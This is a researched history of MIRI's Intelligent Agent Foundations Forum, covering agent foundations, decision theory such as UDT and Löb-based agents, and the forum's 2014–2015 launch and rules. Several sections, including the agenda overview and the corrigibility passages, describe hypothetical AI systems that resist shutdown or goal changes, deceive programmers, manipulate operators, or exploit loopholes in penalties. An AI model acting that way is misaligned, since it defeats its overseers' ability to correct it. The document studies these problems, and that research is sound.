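# The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and its move into the AI Alignment Forum

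## The research and where it was discussed before 2014

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) was a website for mathematical research on how an ideal intelligent agent should reason and make decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, launched it in November 2014, and the AI Alignment Forum replaced it in October 2018. Researchers had been discussing the same problems since 2009 on LessWrong, a public group blog about rationality and AI, and on mailing lists with far fewer readers.

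### What MIRI meant by agent foundations

MIRI is concerned with artificial intelligence that exceeds people in general reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) laid out the institute's research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system would by default have reasons to take resources that people are using and to resist attempts to change its goals. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

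Good test results would not be enough to show that a system is aligned. In their example, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to design an oscillator circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on the motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that solution in a simulation that included only the features of the board that seemed relevant.

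Agent foundations is the theory that MIRI wanted before anyone builds such a system. It begins with an exact statement of the problem that a reliable agent has to solve. Soares and Fallenstein compare it to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of possible moves. No computer can search that tree, but the description, which Poe lacked, gave programmers something to approximate.

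The agenda favours problems that could be worked on immediately and that few others were studying. It leaves out program verification, which means proving that software does what it should, because an active community was already working on it. It also favours questions that people could not safely hand over to an AI system, because an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers could not be relied on to remove those reasons.

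Whether theory has to come first is open to dispute. Soares and Fallenstein grant that application has often come before theory, and claim only that certain insights must come early where mistakes can cost lives. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), they also concede that a satisfactory theory of decisions may not exist, or may be found only after the machines are built.

Many of the problems arise because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. A later survey, *Embedded Agency* (2019), points out that such an agent's models must fit inside the environment they describe, and that the agent must treat itself as another physical system whose parts could be modified.

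### Decisions when a predictor has modelled the agent

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, is the standard test case. A predictor that has studied the agent offers it two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor is almost always right, and it makes its prediction before the agent chooses.

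Under causal decision theory, the dominant view among decision theorists, an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences. Its choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If *p* is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever *p* is, and almost always leaves with $1,000.

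Evidential decision theory is the traditional rival. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between staff of MIRI and of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines it as choosing the action for which things go best, conditional on choosing it. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the agent's expected winnings are $990,000 given that it takes one box and $11,000 given that it takes both, so an evidential agent takes one.

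An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) does too, but the two behave differently in a variant of the problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent, on seeing the million, to leave the $1,000 behind. An evidential agent that sees a full box already counts the million as certain, so it takes both boxes, just as a causal agent would. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, a complete rule for what to do on each observation, and judges it as if it had not yet observed anything. The policy of taking only the large box when it is full is worth $1,000,000 and the policy of taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes only the large box even when it can see the money in both.

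Many philosophers think this is a mistake. Wolfgang Schwarz, replying to later work by MIRI researchers, holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. In his view, the fact that people who take one box end up richer does not show that they chose well. Part of the disagreement is over which question a decision theory should answer. Schwarz's argument is about what an agent should do once it is facing the boxes, while MIRI's researchers were asking what kind of agent to build. A programmer whose agent will meet a predictor does better to write one that takes a single box.

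Evidential reasoning also fails in a way that no appeal to design can excuse. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that trades shares estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, asks it for $100 million. The researcher sends this demand only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the message has arrived, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is one.

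Soares and Fallenstein argue that a capable machine can't be relied on to repair such faults in itself. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A causal agent that knows it will soon face an exact copy of itself has good reason to rewrite its program so that both versions cooperate. If it hasn't done so by the time the copy exists, it will refuse to make the same change, because it now treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. Causal agents would therefore correct their reasoning about future copies and predictors, but not about those that already exist.

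UDT avoids this by treating a decision as the output of an algorithm, which is the same wherever that algorithm runs, whether in a copy or in a predictor's model. But it is hard to say what else would be different if a deterministic program returned an output that it doesn't actually return. It is also unclear how to treat a copy that is written in another programming language or matches the original only 98% of the time. In 2014 nobody had a satisfactory answer, though researchers had partial formal versions of UDT that search for mathematical proofs about each option.

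### Logic, self-trust and correction

Standard probability theory cannot describe logical uncertainty, the state of a reasoner who knows all the relevant facts but has not finished working out what follows from them. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone may know the machine's exact design and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because the calculation is too long. An agent faces the same uncertainty whenever it tries to predict what a piece of software will do or where a plan will lead. One natural approach is to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, but keeping those probabilities fully consistent would require knowing every logical consequence of every sentence, which the reasoner cannot do.

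A related problem concerns agents that reason about themselves or about improved versions of themselves. An AI building a smarter successor cannot check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. The AI instead needs a general argument that the successor's reasoning is trustworthy. The obvious argument is that the successor reasons as the AI does, and that the AI's own reasoning is sound. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, and a system that assumes its own soundness is inconsistent. MIRI calls this barrier the Löbian obstacle. Practical machines may not reason by formal proof, but Soares and Fallenstein write that many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts at probabilistic logic.

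Corrigibility is the property of an agent that does not resist correction or shutdown by its developers. The usual example is a shutdown button. An agent that values its ordinary work above being switched off has a reason to keep people away from the button, while an agent designed to value shutdown more than work has a reason to press it itself. The task is to find preferences that make the agent shut down when someone presses the button but leave it indifferent to whether anyone does. Soares and Fallenstein expect that a capable agent penalized for deception would look for manipulation that the penalty's definition does not cover.

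### LessWrong, the private list and the Google group

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI started LessWrong in February 2009. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, begun by Issa Rice, the site soon became the main place for work on updateless and related theories. Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle called counterfactual mugging there in March 2009. In the puzzle, a perfectly reliable predictor tosses a coin and, on tails, asks the agent for money. On heads, it pays the agent a much larger sum, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. An agent that has seen tails gains nothing by paying, but agents disposed to pay do better on average.

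Wei Dai used the puzzle as the first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, his 13 August 2009 post introducing what readers later called UDT. Dai's agent considers all the programs that might make up its world, estimates how each would run given each possible output of the agent, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. It never updates its probabilities on what it has seen. The estimates come from an unspecified "mathematical intuition", and Dai described maximising expected utility under mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder. UDT depended from the start on an unsolved problem in logical uncertainty. A revision in February 2010 had the agent choose among whole policies.

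An open site helped this work. In a comment in *Stupid questions open thread round 4*, Dai recalled running a busy mailing list before LessWrong but getting these ideas across to at most one or two people. Dai credited Yudkowsky's essays with creating a community that could discuss them.

Some of the most technical work nevertheless took place on a private mailing list, decision-theory-workshop. In April 2010 Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, a 2006 book on paradoxes from physics to ethics, sent the list a puzzle called "agent simulates predictor". It is Newcomb's problem with an agent that has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn what is in the opaque box, after which taking both boxes looks better whatever the simulation shows. The predictor cannot run the agent in full, but it can work out by general reasoning that such an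 agent will take both. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a later post, shows how a predictor with less computing time than the agent can still foresee the agent's choice. The predictor has stronger axioms, which let it prove that the agent's proofs are reliable, and it then finds a short proof that the agent will take both boxes. If the agent instead has the stronger axioms and less computing time, it takes one box and wins the million.

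Drescher's problem reached LessWrong readers in stages. In the discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010), posted on 14 November, a newcomer asked which problems in decision theory were still open. Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote as cousin_it, named five and described Drescher's in one sentence. Nesov objected that a predictor whose answer the agent can compute is just a rock. The two then argued about proposals that only members of the private list had seen, including a patch of Dai's that had already failed. Slepnev warned other readers that the exchange drew on the list and told them to read at their own risk. He published the full problem on LessWrong on 19 May 2011, thirteen months after Drescher had posed it.

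Dai answered Nesov's objection in the same thread thirteen years later, because other people might still come across it and wonder about it. Dai wrote that the predictor is not like a rock, because it reasons about how the agent will use its computing power. Dai still considered the problem open.

The delay was longer for Dai's own attempt at a solution, UDT2, in which the agent also chooses how long to calculate before it commits. Dai sent it to the list in 2011. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Slepnev described it publicly in September 2013 and Dai did so in January 2014.

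Credit also became hard to trace. Dai believed that Drescher had distilled the puzzle from a bargaining game in which a person and a powerful predictor each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that player's number in dollars. The person writes 9, and the predictor, foreseeing this, writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein attributed the game to a 2011 text by Slepnev. In *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, Dai reported finding no description of the game in that text and recalled being the first to propose it.

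By 2014 there was less technical discussion on LessWrong too. On 10 May Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Squark, posted *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI* ("friendly" AI). The group was for research-level and mathematical discussion, and Kosoy suggested topics including decision theory, logical uncertainty and the Löbian obstacle. When a reader asked why this discussion should move off LessWrong, she answered that little of it still took place there, that it could get lost among posts on other subjects, and that some possible contributors did not read the site. She added that at least five readers seemed to think technical discussion did not belong there. Another reader thought she was reading too much into the site's voting system.

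Others worried that published results might help a hobbyist build a dangerous AI. Kosoy agreed that the group would need rules about what was safe to publish, but thought the field's shortage of researchers mattered more.

A commenter named Vladimir pointed out that the group's scope was close to that of the decision theory list, by then dormant, and wondered whether reviving the list would be better. Kosoy had not known it existed. "Maybe it needs more publicity," she replied, and said she wanted to cover more than decision theory.

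Researchers still had no specialist venue whose archive outsiders could read and cite. Every LessWrong post had a public link, but the site's readers came for many other subjects. The specialists' mailing list had gone quiet, and its archive was closed to outsiders. A new Google group would start without that work, and its founder had only just heard of it.

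## Opening the forum and setting its rules, November 2014 to March 2015

MIRI put a specialist site online in November 2014, before choosing a name for it. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, opened the site with *Welcome!* (2014), a post inviting technical "Friendly AI" research whether or not it was connected with MIRI. GreaterWrong (2014), a website that lists the forum's old posts together with LessWrong's archive, dates the post 4 November. Anyone could read the forum, but only people MIRI had invited could post or comment. Fallenstein thought MIRI would probably not take contributions from anyone else until at least early 2015.

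Fallenstein thanked Elliott Jin for helping to set up the forum and Vladimir Slepnev for "the initial impetus". Slepnev had belonged to the private decision theory list that the forum replaced. The forum's first members were a few of the list's veterans, and outsiders could read their discussions for the first time.

Fallenstein gave two reasons for a separate site. LessWrong had carried some of these discussions, but Friendly AI research had never been entirely on topic there. MIRI also had results that it had not yet written up. A stand-alone technical report must explain why anyone would want the result, which took more work than the mathematics. On a forum whose readers already knew the background, MIRI could leave out most of that explanation.

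Patrick LaVictoire, who announced the forum's opening to outsiders in March 2015, told LessWrong's readers more bluntly that academic researchers sent to LessWrong had wondered why people there were discussing "polyamory, cryonics, and Harry Potter" alongside decision theory. (Yudkowsky had written a long Harry Potter fan fiction about rationality.) The other subjects also drew far more discussion. On 17 November 2014, Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, posted an essay on the new forum about AI systems that improve themselves. GreaterWrong shows seven comments on it. A LessWrong thread from the same day, which asked supporters of the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" movement to explain their views, has 621.

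### The first posts

Fallenstein promised to write about four topics within two weeks. One was a mathematical model of ideal reasoners that share a world with others like them. Such models tend to break down when an agent tries to predict another that is predicting it in turn and means to do the opposite. Fallenstein avoided this problem by letting agents randomise, as players do in game theory, and looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The same approach would yield a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, that could reason about other agents as powerful as itself.

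Another topic was utility indifference, Stuart Armstrong's proposal for adjusting an agent's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a change to them. Fallenstein had a new variant that avoided the problems described in MIRI's paper on corrigibility, but warned that it might introduce others.

Fallenstein also had a theorem about UDT agents that search for proofs before they act. It concerns "fair" decision problems, which, roughly speaking, reward an agent only for what it chooses and not for how it reasons. Every decision theory fails on some fair problem, but for any provably fair problem, a UDT agent succeeds if it searches through long enough proofs.

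The remaining idea was a safer oracle, a system whose only job is to predict what will happen. An oracle that aims at accuracy may have an incentive to manipulate its operators to make them easier to predict. Fallenstein thought there might be a way to remove that incentive, but said the idea had known faults and probably undiscovered ones.

Most of the promised work appeared on time. GreaterWrong dates posts on the ideal reasoners, the UDT theorem and the oracle to 15 November, eleven days after Fallenstein's welcome. These times probably record a rearrangement of the forum rather than when each post first appeared, because five of the posts are dated within two minutes of each other and the welcome already mentions one of the five as the first of its series.

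Fallenstein explained the rearrangement in *Main vs. Discussion* (2014). The front page would now show a preview of each "Main" post but only the title of each "Discussion" post. Main was for finished work that a regular reader would find interesting and easy to follow. Discussion was for the details of a technical proof, or for a quick argument that left readers to fill in many of the steps. Fallenstein wanted members to do research on the forum as well as present it, without the rough work getting in the way of the finished work. One member, who wanted to read everything anyway, found the distinction arbitrary and the choice mildly annoying, and suggested that authors could instead write "this is a new result" or "this is a popular explanation" at the top.

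Conversation was slow at first. The six research posts that GreaterWrong dates to 15 November have between 0 and 13 comments each. A commenter on the welcome post had expected this because mathematical proposals take longer to write, read and digest than ordinary forum posts. The commenter had urged people not to be discouraged if nobody seemed to be responding.

Abram Demski, later a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, posted on 17 November, the same day as Christiano. In March 2015, MIRI listed eight of the early articles, which came from six authors and included three by Fallenstein. MIRI described the forum as having been "privately active for several months". Posting was private, but anyone with the address could read the articles, although MIRI had not yet publicised the site.

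The forum also still needed a name. Fallenstein had invited suggestions in the welcome post, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked for them again on 13 December. MIRI avoided the words "friendly" and "normative" and settled on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The vocabulary of its announcements also changed. Fallenstein had written about Friendly AI, but in March LaVictoire wrote about "value alignment", the problem of ensuring that machines pursue the goals their developers intended rather than getting stuck on a proxy for them.

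### How an outsider could join

Some people who answered Bensinger compared the closed forum with MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians where users gain privileges as others vote for their contributions. MathOverflow's founders, Anton Geraschenko and David Zureick-Brown, gave MIRI advice that led to many of the rules for opening the forum. The administrators shared a draft of these rules with existing members a few days before the planned opening. They also wanted to match the standard of Hacker News, where users submit links to articles and vote on them. Their ideal was "a transparent box where high-quality conversation happens", with a careful way to let in new contributors.

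The draft divided users into two tiers. Members could post, comment and Like other people's contributions. Everyone else could read the forum and submit links to work they had published elsewhere, but could not Like anything. The system was stricter than that of MathOverflow, where a newcomer's question is public from the start.

In the spring of 2015, a non-member could log in with a Facebook account and submit a titled link to work posted elsewhere, such as a proof about Newcomb's problem on a personal blog. At first only members and the person who submitted the link could see it. Once one member had Liked it, any member could reply, and a second Like made it visible to everyone.

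If a member then asked a question about the proof, the student could answer, but the answer counted as a new non-member contribution and needed two Likes of its own before the public could see it. The student would become a member only after submitting good original work, and links to other people's work would not earn an invitation. The administrators decided what was good enough, and the draft gave the number required only as "a few links". Once admitted, the student could post directly and would help judge links from non-members.

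This gave the members most of the control over what the public saw. A link stayed hidden until at least two members Liked it, so they did not have to read and formally reject unwanted submissions. That kept out spam and weak work, but because only a small group could Like anything, a good submission could also stay hidden if too few members had read it. The administrators hoped to let members recommend new people directly, but had not yet built a way to do so.

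Soon after the forum opened, a newcomer complained about the hidden replies. The newcomer's link had received its two Likes and become public, but readers who had not logged in could see only a member's question beneath it and not the newcomer's answer. The newcomer suggested that once a link had passed the threshold, its author's replies should be visible too, and added that hiding all comments from new people might discourage them. Someone on the forum's side replied that the first suggestion "seems like a good feature request".

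The Facebook login also drew complaints. A commenter in Oxford had no Facebook account, knew many productive people there who had also decided against one, and asked for a Google login as an immediate necessity. The forum's organisers agreed that adding one was a high priority. They had chosen Facebook because it was one of the simpler ways to keep out automated spam, and they had little programming time to spend on alternatives.

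In November Fallenstein called the forum's software "fairly minimal and a little rough around the edges", and LaVictoire repeated the description in March, when the forum was about to open to strangers. Fallenstein, Jin and Alice Monday had worked on the code, which MIRI published on GitHub so that others could help improve it. Contributors wrote in Pandoc markdown, a way of formatting plain text, and could typeset formulas in LaTeX.

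### What contributors could discuss

The draft rules also sorted subjects by how well they fitted the forum. The topics of MIRI's research agenda were definitely welcome:

- decision theory, corrigibility and logical uncertainty
- value learning, or how a machine could find out what people want
- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can trust a successor that is smarter than itself
- naturalized induction, or how an agent should learn about a world that it is part of

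Mathematical groundwork for self-modifying agents, the abstract properties of goal systems, and workable models of MIRI's topics were also generally welcome. Recent advances in AI and machine learning were welcome only if the author connected them to one of the relevant topics. The same condition applied to existential risks, effective altruism (the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good), human rationality, mathematical logic and the philosophy of mind. The administrators planned a button for reporting off-topic posts.

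LessWrong's readers saw harsher wording at the launch. LaVictoire's opening post, *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), at first listed "recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning" among subjects moderators might close down, without the exception for relevant connections. It also ruled out "anything that cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically".

Readers objected to the second exclusion on practical grounds. One pointed out that the rule could be taken to forbid working through informal examples, which someone has to do before anyone can see what a formal theory should cover. The same reader worried that people would put weak ideas into mathematical form to get past the rule. Another brought up OpenCog, a project to build a general AI whose design had no single formal theory behind it. Under the rule as written, even experimental results from a working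 OpenCog system would be off topic. This reader advised LaVictoire to prohibit non-technical philosophising instead, since that was what he wanted to keep out.

LaVictoire had meant to encourage half-formalised work, and asked for better wording. The revised post excludes "non-technical philosophizing" and no longer mentions what can or cannot be formalised. Read strictly, the original rule would have ruled out early work on several problems on MIRI's own agenda, because they lacked a satisfactory formal statement in 2015.

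The exclusion of machine learning caused more anger. One reader accepted that MIRI wanted a forum for AI safety rather than AI in general, but thought the wording would put off researchers in the field who were sympathetic to safety work. The reader proposed excluding only advances unconnected to formal safety measures. Another wrote, "Well enjoy your anti-rationalist ivory tower; I won't be participating."

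A defender of the rule replied that the forum had to be about the groundwork for safety research that could still work for smarter-than-human AI, and that people had plenty of other places to discuss the latest techniques. A contributor who was working for MIRI while studying for a master's degree in AI gave a more helpful answer. A post arguing, with reasons, that deep learning systems can or cannot learn human values would be on topic, but an article about how well deep learning performs on standard tasks would not. An experiment in teaching a small system its makers' values would probably qualify too.

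The revised text came closer to that distinction. It excluded "general" rather than "recent" advances in machine learning, and restored the exception for anything applied directly to a more relevant area. It also added general futurism to the list of unwelcome subjects, which otherwise stayed much the same. The rules now clearly allowed machine learning researchers to post about alignment. The new wording did not settle the deeper disagreement about whether it is useful to develop safety theory ahead of practical AI.

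MIRI still set the forum's scope. Fallenstein had welcomed work with no connection to MIRI as an organisation, but LaVictoire's list of relevant subjects ends with "anything else that is directly connected to MIRI's research mission". Researchers from other institutions could join, but only if their work addressed the problems MIRI considered important. This restriction gave the forum a focus that LessWrong had lacked. LaVictoire wrote that MIRI wanted a forum that could support high-quality mathematical collaboration while remaining transparent and letting new contributors find and join it directly.

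Some LessWrong readers worried about what their site would lose. One, a supporter of effective altruism who was sympathetic to concerns about superintelligence but doubted that MIRI's research could make progress, asked where people with similar views should now take their questions. This reader had friends who might become donors, and wondered whether everyone at MIRI had left LessWrong for good. Someone replied that LessWrong remained a great place for subjects the forum excluded, and that they hoped to post some of the forum's more digestible work there.

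### Dating the March opening

Sources give three different dates for the forum's opening. MIRI (2015) announced on its blog on 18 March that it was launching the forum "today". LaVictoire also wrote "today" in his LessWrong announcement, which GreaterWrong (2015) dates to 20 March at 0:35 UTC, still the afternoon of 19 March in California. The third date, 23 March, appears in a wiki entry about the Alignment Forum on the Effective Altruism Forum. A revision by Pablo (2022) gives it as the date of LaVictoire's opening post, and GreaterWrong has the same date for that post.

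The post must be older than that. MIRI quoted from it in the launch notice of 18 March, and LaVictoire directed LessWrong's readers to it the next day. He says in the post that contributors plan to summarise the forum's existing work "in the next few days", and at least two of those summaries were online by 22 March. The later date may come from an edit, but this is a guess based on LaVictoire having revised the post after readers objected to its list of topics.

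The best estimate for the public launch is therefore 18 March 2015, and the announcement on LessWrong followed a day later, California time. An early submission fits this order. Vanessa Kosoy, who had founded the Google group the previous May, submitted a link to an essay on UDT that she had posted on LessWrong two days earlier. GreaterWrong dates the submission to 19:03 UTC on 19 March, more than five hours before LaVictoire's announcement.

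More links followed within days. On 22 March Kaj Sotala, who had recently written a paper on concept learning in AI, linked to a document about a corrigible AI that can copy itself. LaVictoire linked to a simple model of a corrigibility problem the same day, so members evidently used the format too. Newcomers could start with three digests of the winter's work, in which LaVictoire, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor summarised the posts on updateless decision theory, corrigibility and reflective oracles.

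## Decision theory in provability logic, 2014 to 2015

The forum's first large body of work was on agents that decide by proving things about their own actions. Partial versions of updateless decision theory that worked this way already existed in 2014. Over the forum's first winter, Vladimir Slepnev, Benja Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and others restated the theory in provability logic, a formal language for reasoning about what a set of axioms can prove. This let them work out exactly what such an agent would do in a given problem and prove where it would succeed or fail.

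### Löb's theorem

An agent that acts on proofs needs axioms. The forum's agents used Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA also covers statements about what a program will do and about what PA itself can prove. Logicians have studied provability logic since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. In this logic, □A stands for "PA proves A".

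In 1955 Martin Löb published a theorem about statements of the form □A → A, or "if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves A, then A is true". Anyone who trusts PA believes this for every A, but Löb showed that PA can prove it only when PA can also prove A. In symbols, □(□A → A) → □A.

LaVictoire uses the example of 2 + 2 = 5 in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015). If A is 2 + 2 = 5, then □A → A means that PA never proves 2 + 2 = 5, or equivalently that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

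LaVictoire wrote the introduction to explain why so many MIRI papers cite a theorem from 1955. His short answer, quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), is that the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

This self-reference can help an agent, and several of the forum's members had already used it in work on the prisoner's dilemma. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that play the game once and can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

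Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let A be the statement "both cooperate". If PA proves A, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both do. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A, and the two programs cooperate. They don't need identical source code, and neither ever cooperates with a program that defects.

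### Choosing between five and ten dollars

The same theorem can lead a badly designed agent into an absurd choice. Suppose an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Its programmer gives it this rule: "Take the five if PA proves that taking the five yields $5 and taking the ten yields $0. Otherwise, take the ten." The rule looks safe because the agent gives up the ten only if it has a proof that taking the ten yields less.

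Let S be the statement the agent is trying to prove, "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". Suppose PA proves S. The agent then takes the five and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten, and in standard logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S, and the agent takes the five.

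PA proved that the agent gets nothing if it takes the ten. This is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and it doesn't take the ten because it found the proof. Researchers on the forum called such misleading implications "spurious counterfactuals".

Slepnev found a way around this trap when he put UDT into provability logic, which LaVictoire believed nobody had done before. The resulting algorithm, modal UDT, does not compare what it has proved about one action with what it has proved about another. In the form Fallenstein gave it, it works as follows:

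1. Rank the possible outcomes from best to worst, and put the possible actions in a fixed order.
2. Take the best outcome, and go through the actions in order. For each one, check whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome".
3. On finding such a proof, take that action and stop.
4. If no action passes the test, do the same with the next-best outcome, and so on down the list.
5. If the list runs out, take a default action.

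In the choice between the two notes, the best outcome is $10. Suppose the five comes first in the order of actions. The agent checks whether PA proves "if I take the five, I get $10". The five is worth only $5, so this statement is true only if the agent doesn't take the five. But if PA proved it, the agent would take the five, and the statement would be false. As long as PA proves only truths, no such proof exists. The agent moves on to "if I take the ten, I get $10", which PA easily proves, and takes the ten.

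If the ten comes first, the agent takes it at once. PA can then prove that the agent doesn't take the five, and therefore that taking the five would bring $10. This spurious proof doesn't affect the choice, because the agent has already stopped. A commenter used a case like this to correct Slepnev, who had written that the agent could never prove spurious implications. The commenter's corrected claim was that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

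In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give the general reason, which they credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would then take either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that really leads to the best outcome. Older versions of UDT got this protection from an explicit rule called "playing chicken with the universe." Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action.

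Modal UDT is protected from the following kind of mistake only when it reasons about itself. Suppose the options High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the algorithm to advise a program that always chooses Low. PA can prove that the program never chooses Med, and therefore that if it chose Med it would get 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it recommends Med. Fallenstein first looked for conditions on the problem that would rule out such mistakes, then found that they could occur even when the conditions held.

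No ordinary computer can run the algorithm as written, because no finite search can establish in general that a proof doesn't exist. Soares and Fallenstein present the algorithm as a definition of what it means to choose the best action rather than as a practical method.

The agent's definition also seems circular, since its action depends on what PA can prove about that action. Fallenstein deals with this in *A primer on provability logic* using a standard result about fixed points. If a variable appears in a formula only inside boxes, some statement is equivalent to the formula with that statement substituted for the variable, and any two such statements are provably equivalent. The agent's action is therefore uniquely defined, up to provable equivalence.

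### A fair problem for every theory to fail

Fallenstein wanted to know how good modal UDT was in general, which first required exact definitions of a decision theory and a decision problem. In Fallenstein's framework, a problem is a program with a slot for an agent, and it may run the agent to find out what the agent does. If the agent could also run the problem, the two programs would call each other forever, so the agent can only reason about the problem by looking for proofs.

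The framework also defines a fair problem exactly, as one where provability logic can prove that any two agents that act alike get the same outcome. Any problem that only runs the agent, without checking what PA can prove about the agent, is fair. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor decides whether to fill the opaque box by running a copy of the agent. Modal UDT does well on this version because PA can prove that taking only the opaque box brings $1,000,000.

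A predictor that looks for a proof about the agent makes the problem unfair, because it can reward two agents differently for the same action. For example, one agent might always take only the opaque box, and another might do so unless PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, both take one box. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the predictor finds a proof that the first agent takes one box and no such proof for the second.

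Every decision theory in the framework misses the best outcome on some fair problem. A LessWrong user called drnickbone had argued this informally, and Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem. For any theory T, there is a problem, which Fallenstein called "evil", that first works out what T would do when facing this same problem. An agent that does what T would do gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that does anything else gets the best.

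The problem's definition refers to T's behaviour in that same problem, so it again requires the fixed-point result. Once T's choice is settled, every action has a definite payoff that is the same for all agents, so the problem is fair. T gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial agent that always takes some other action gets the best. This is true of any theory T, including modal UDT.

Choosing at random does not help either. In drnickbone's version for agents that randomise, the prize is in whichever of the *N* options T is least likely to pick, so T wins with probability at most 1/*N*.

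Academic philosophers make a similar point about the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Weatherson (2024) notes in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any two theories, there are cases where one does better on average and cases where the other does. Evidential agents' larger winnings in Newcomb's problem are therefore little proof by themselves that evidential theory is better. Fallenstein's theorem goes further, because it gives a fair problem on which any given theory in the framework loses.

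One commenter thought the evil problem relied on a computational trick. To win, the rival has to know what UDT will do, which takes strictly more computation than UDT is allowed. The UDT agent could do just as well if someone told it what its rival had decided, so on this view the rival's advantage is better information rather than greater wisdom.

### Why modal UDT succeeds on each fair problem

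Fallenstein's positive result makes this idea precise. For every provably fair problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome if it searches for proofs from PA and φ together instead of PA alone.

Fallenstein's proof uses the fact that in a fair problem each action *i* leads to a fixed outcome *f*(*i*), even if *f*(*i*) is hard to calculate. It lets φ be the full list of these facts. From PA and φ, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome, so it will take that action unless it stops earlier.

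The agent cannot stop earlier at a worse choice. Suppose it found a proof that some action leads to an outcome better than the best possible one. It would take that action and, because its axioms are true, get that outcome, which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that, among the actions that lead to the best outcome, the agent takes the one that comes first in the order.

This is consistent with the theorem about evil problems, in which the problem is built to beat a theory whose axioms are already fixed. Here the problem comes first, and the axioms are then chosen to be strong enough to solve it. Modal UDT with extra axioms counts as a different decision theory from the version that uses only PA, so it can solve the evil problem aimed at that version, though it has an evil problem of its own.

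In a two-action evil problem aimed at modal UDT with PA alone, that agent finds no proof that either action brings the best outcome. It then proves that the first action brings the second-best outcome, so it takes that action. PA cannot prove that the agent will do this, because it would have to prove that the earlier searches fail. An agent with suitable extra axioms can prove it, so it can also prove that the second action wins, and it takes that action.

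A sceptic could object that φ practically gives the agent the answer, since it lists the outcome of every action. Two improvements partly answer this objection. Paul Christiano suggested comparing modal UDT with rival theories. Fallenstein proved that modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival on any provably fair problem, if modal UDT's axioms can prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets.

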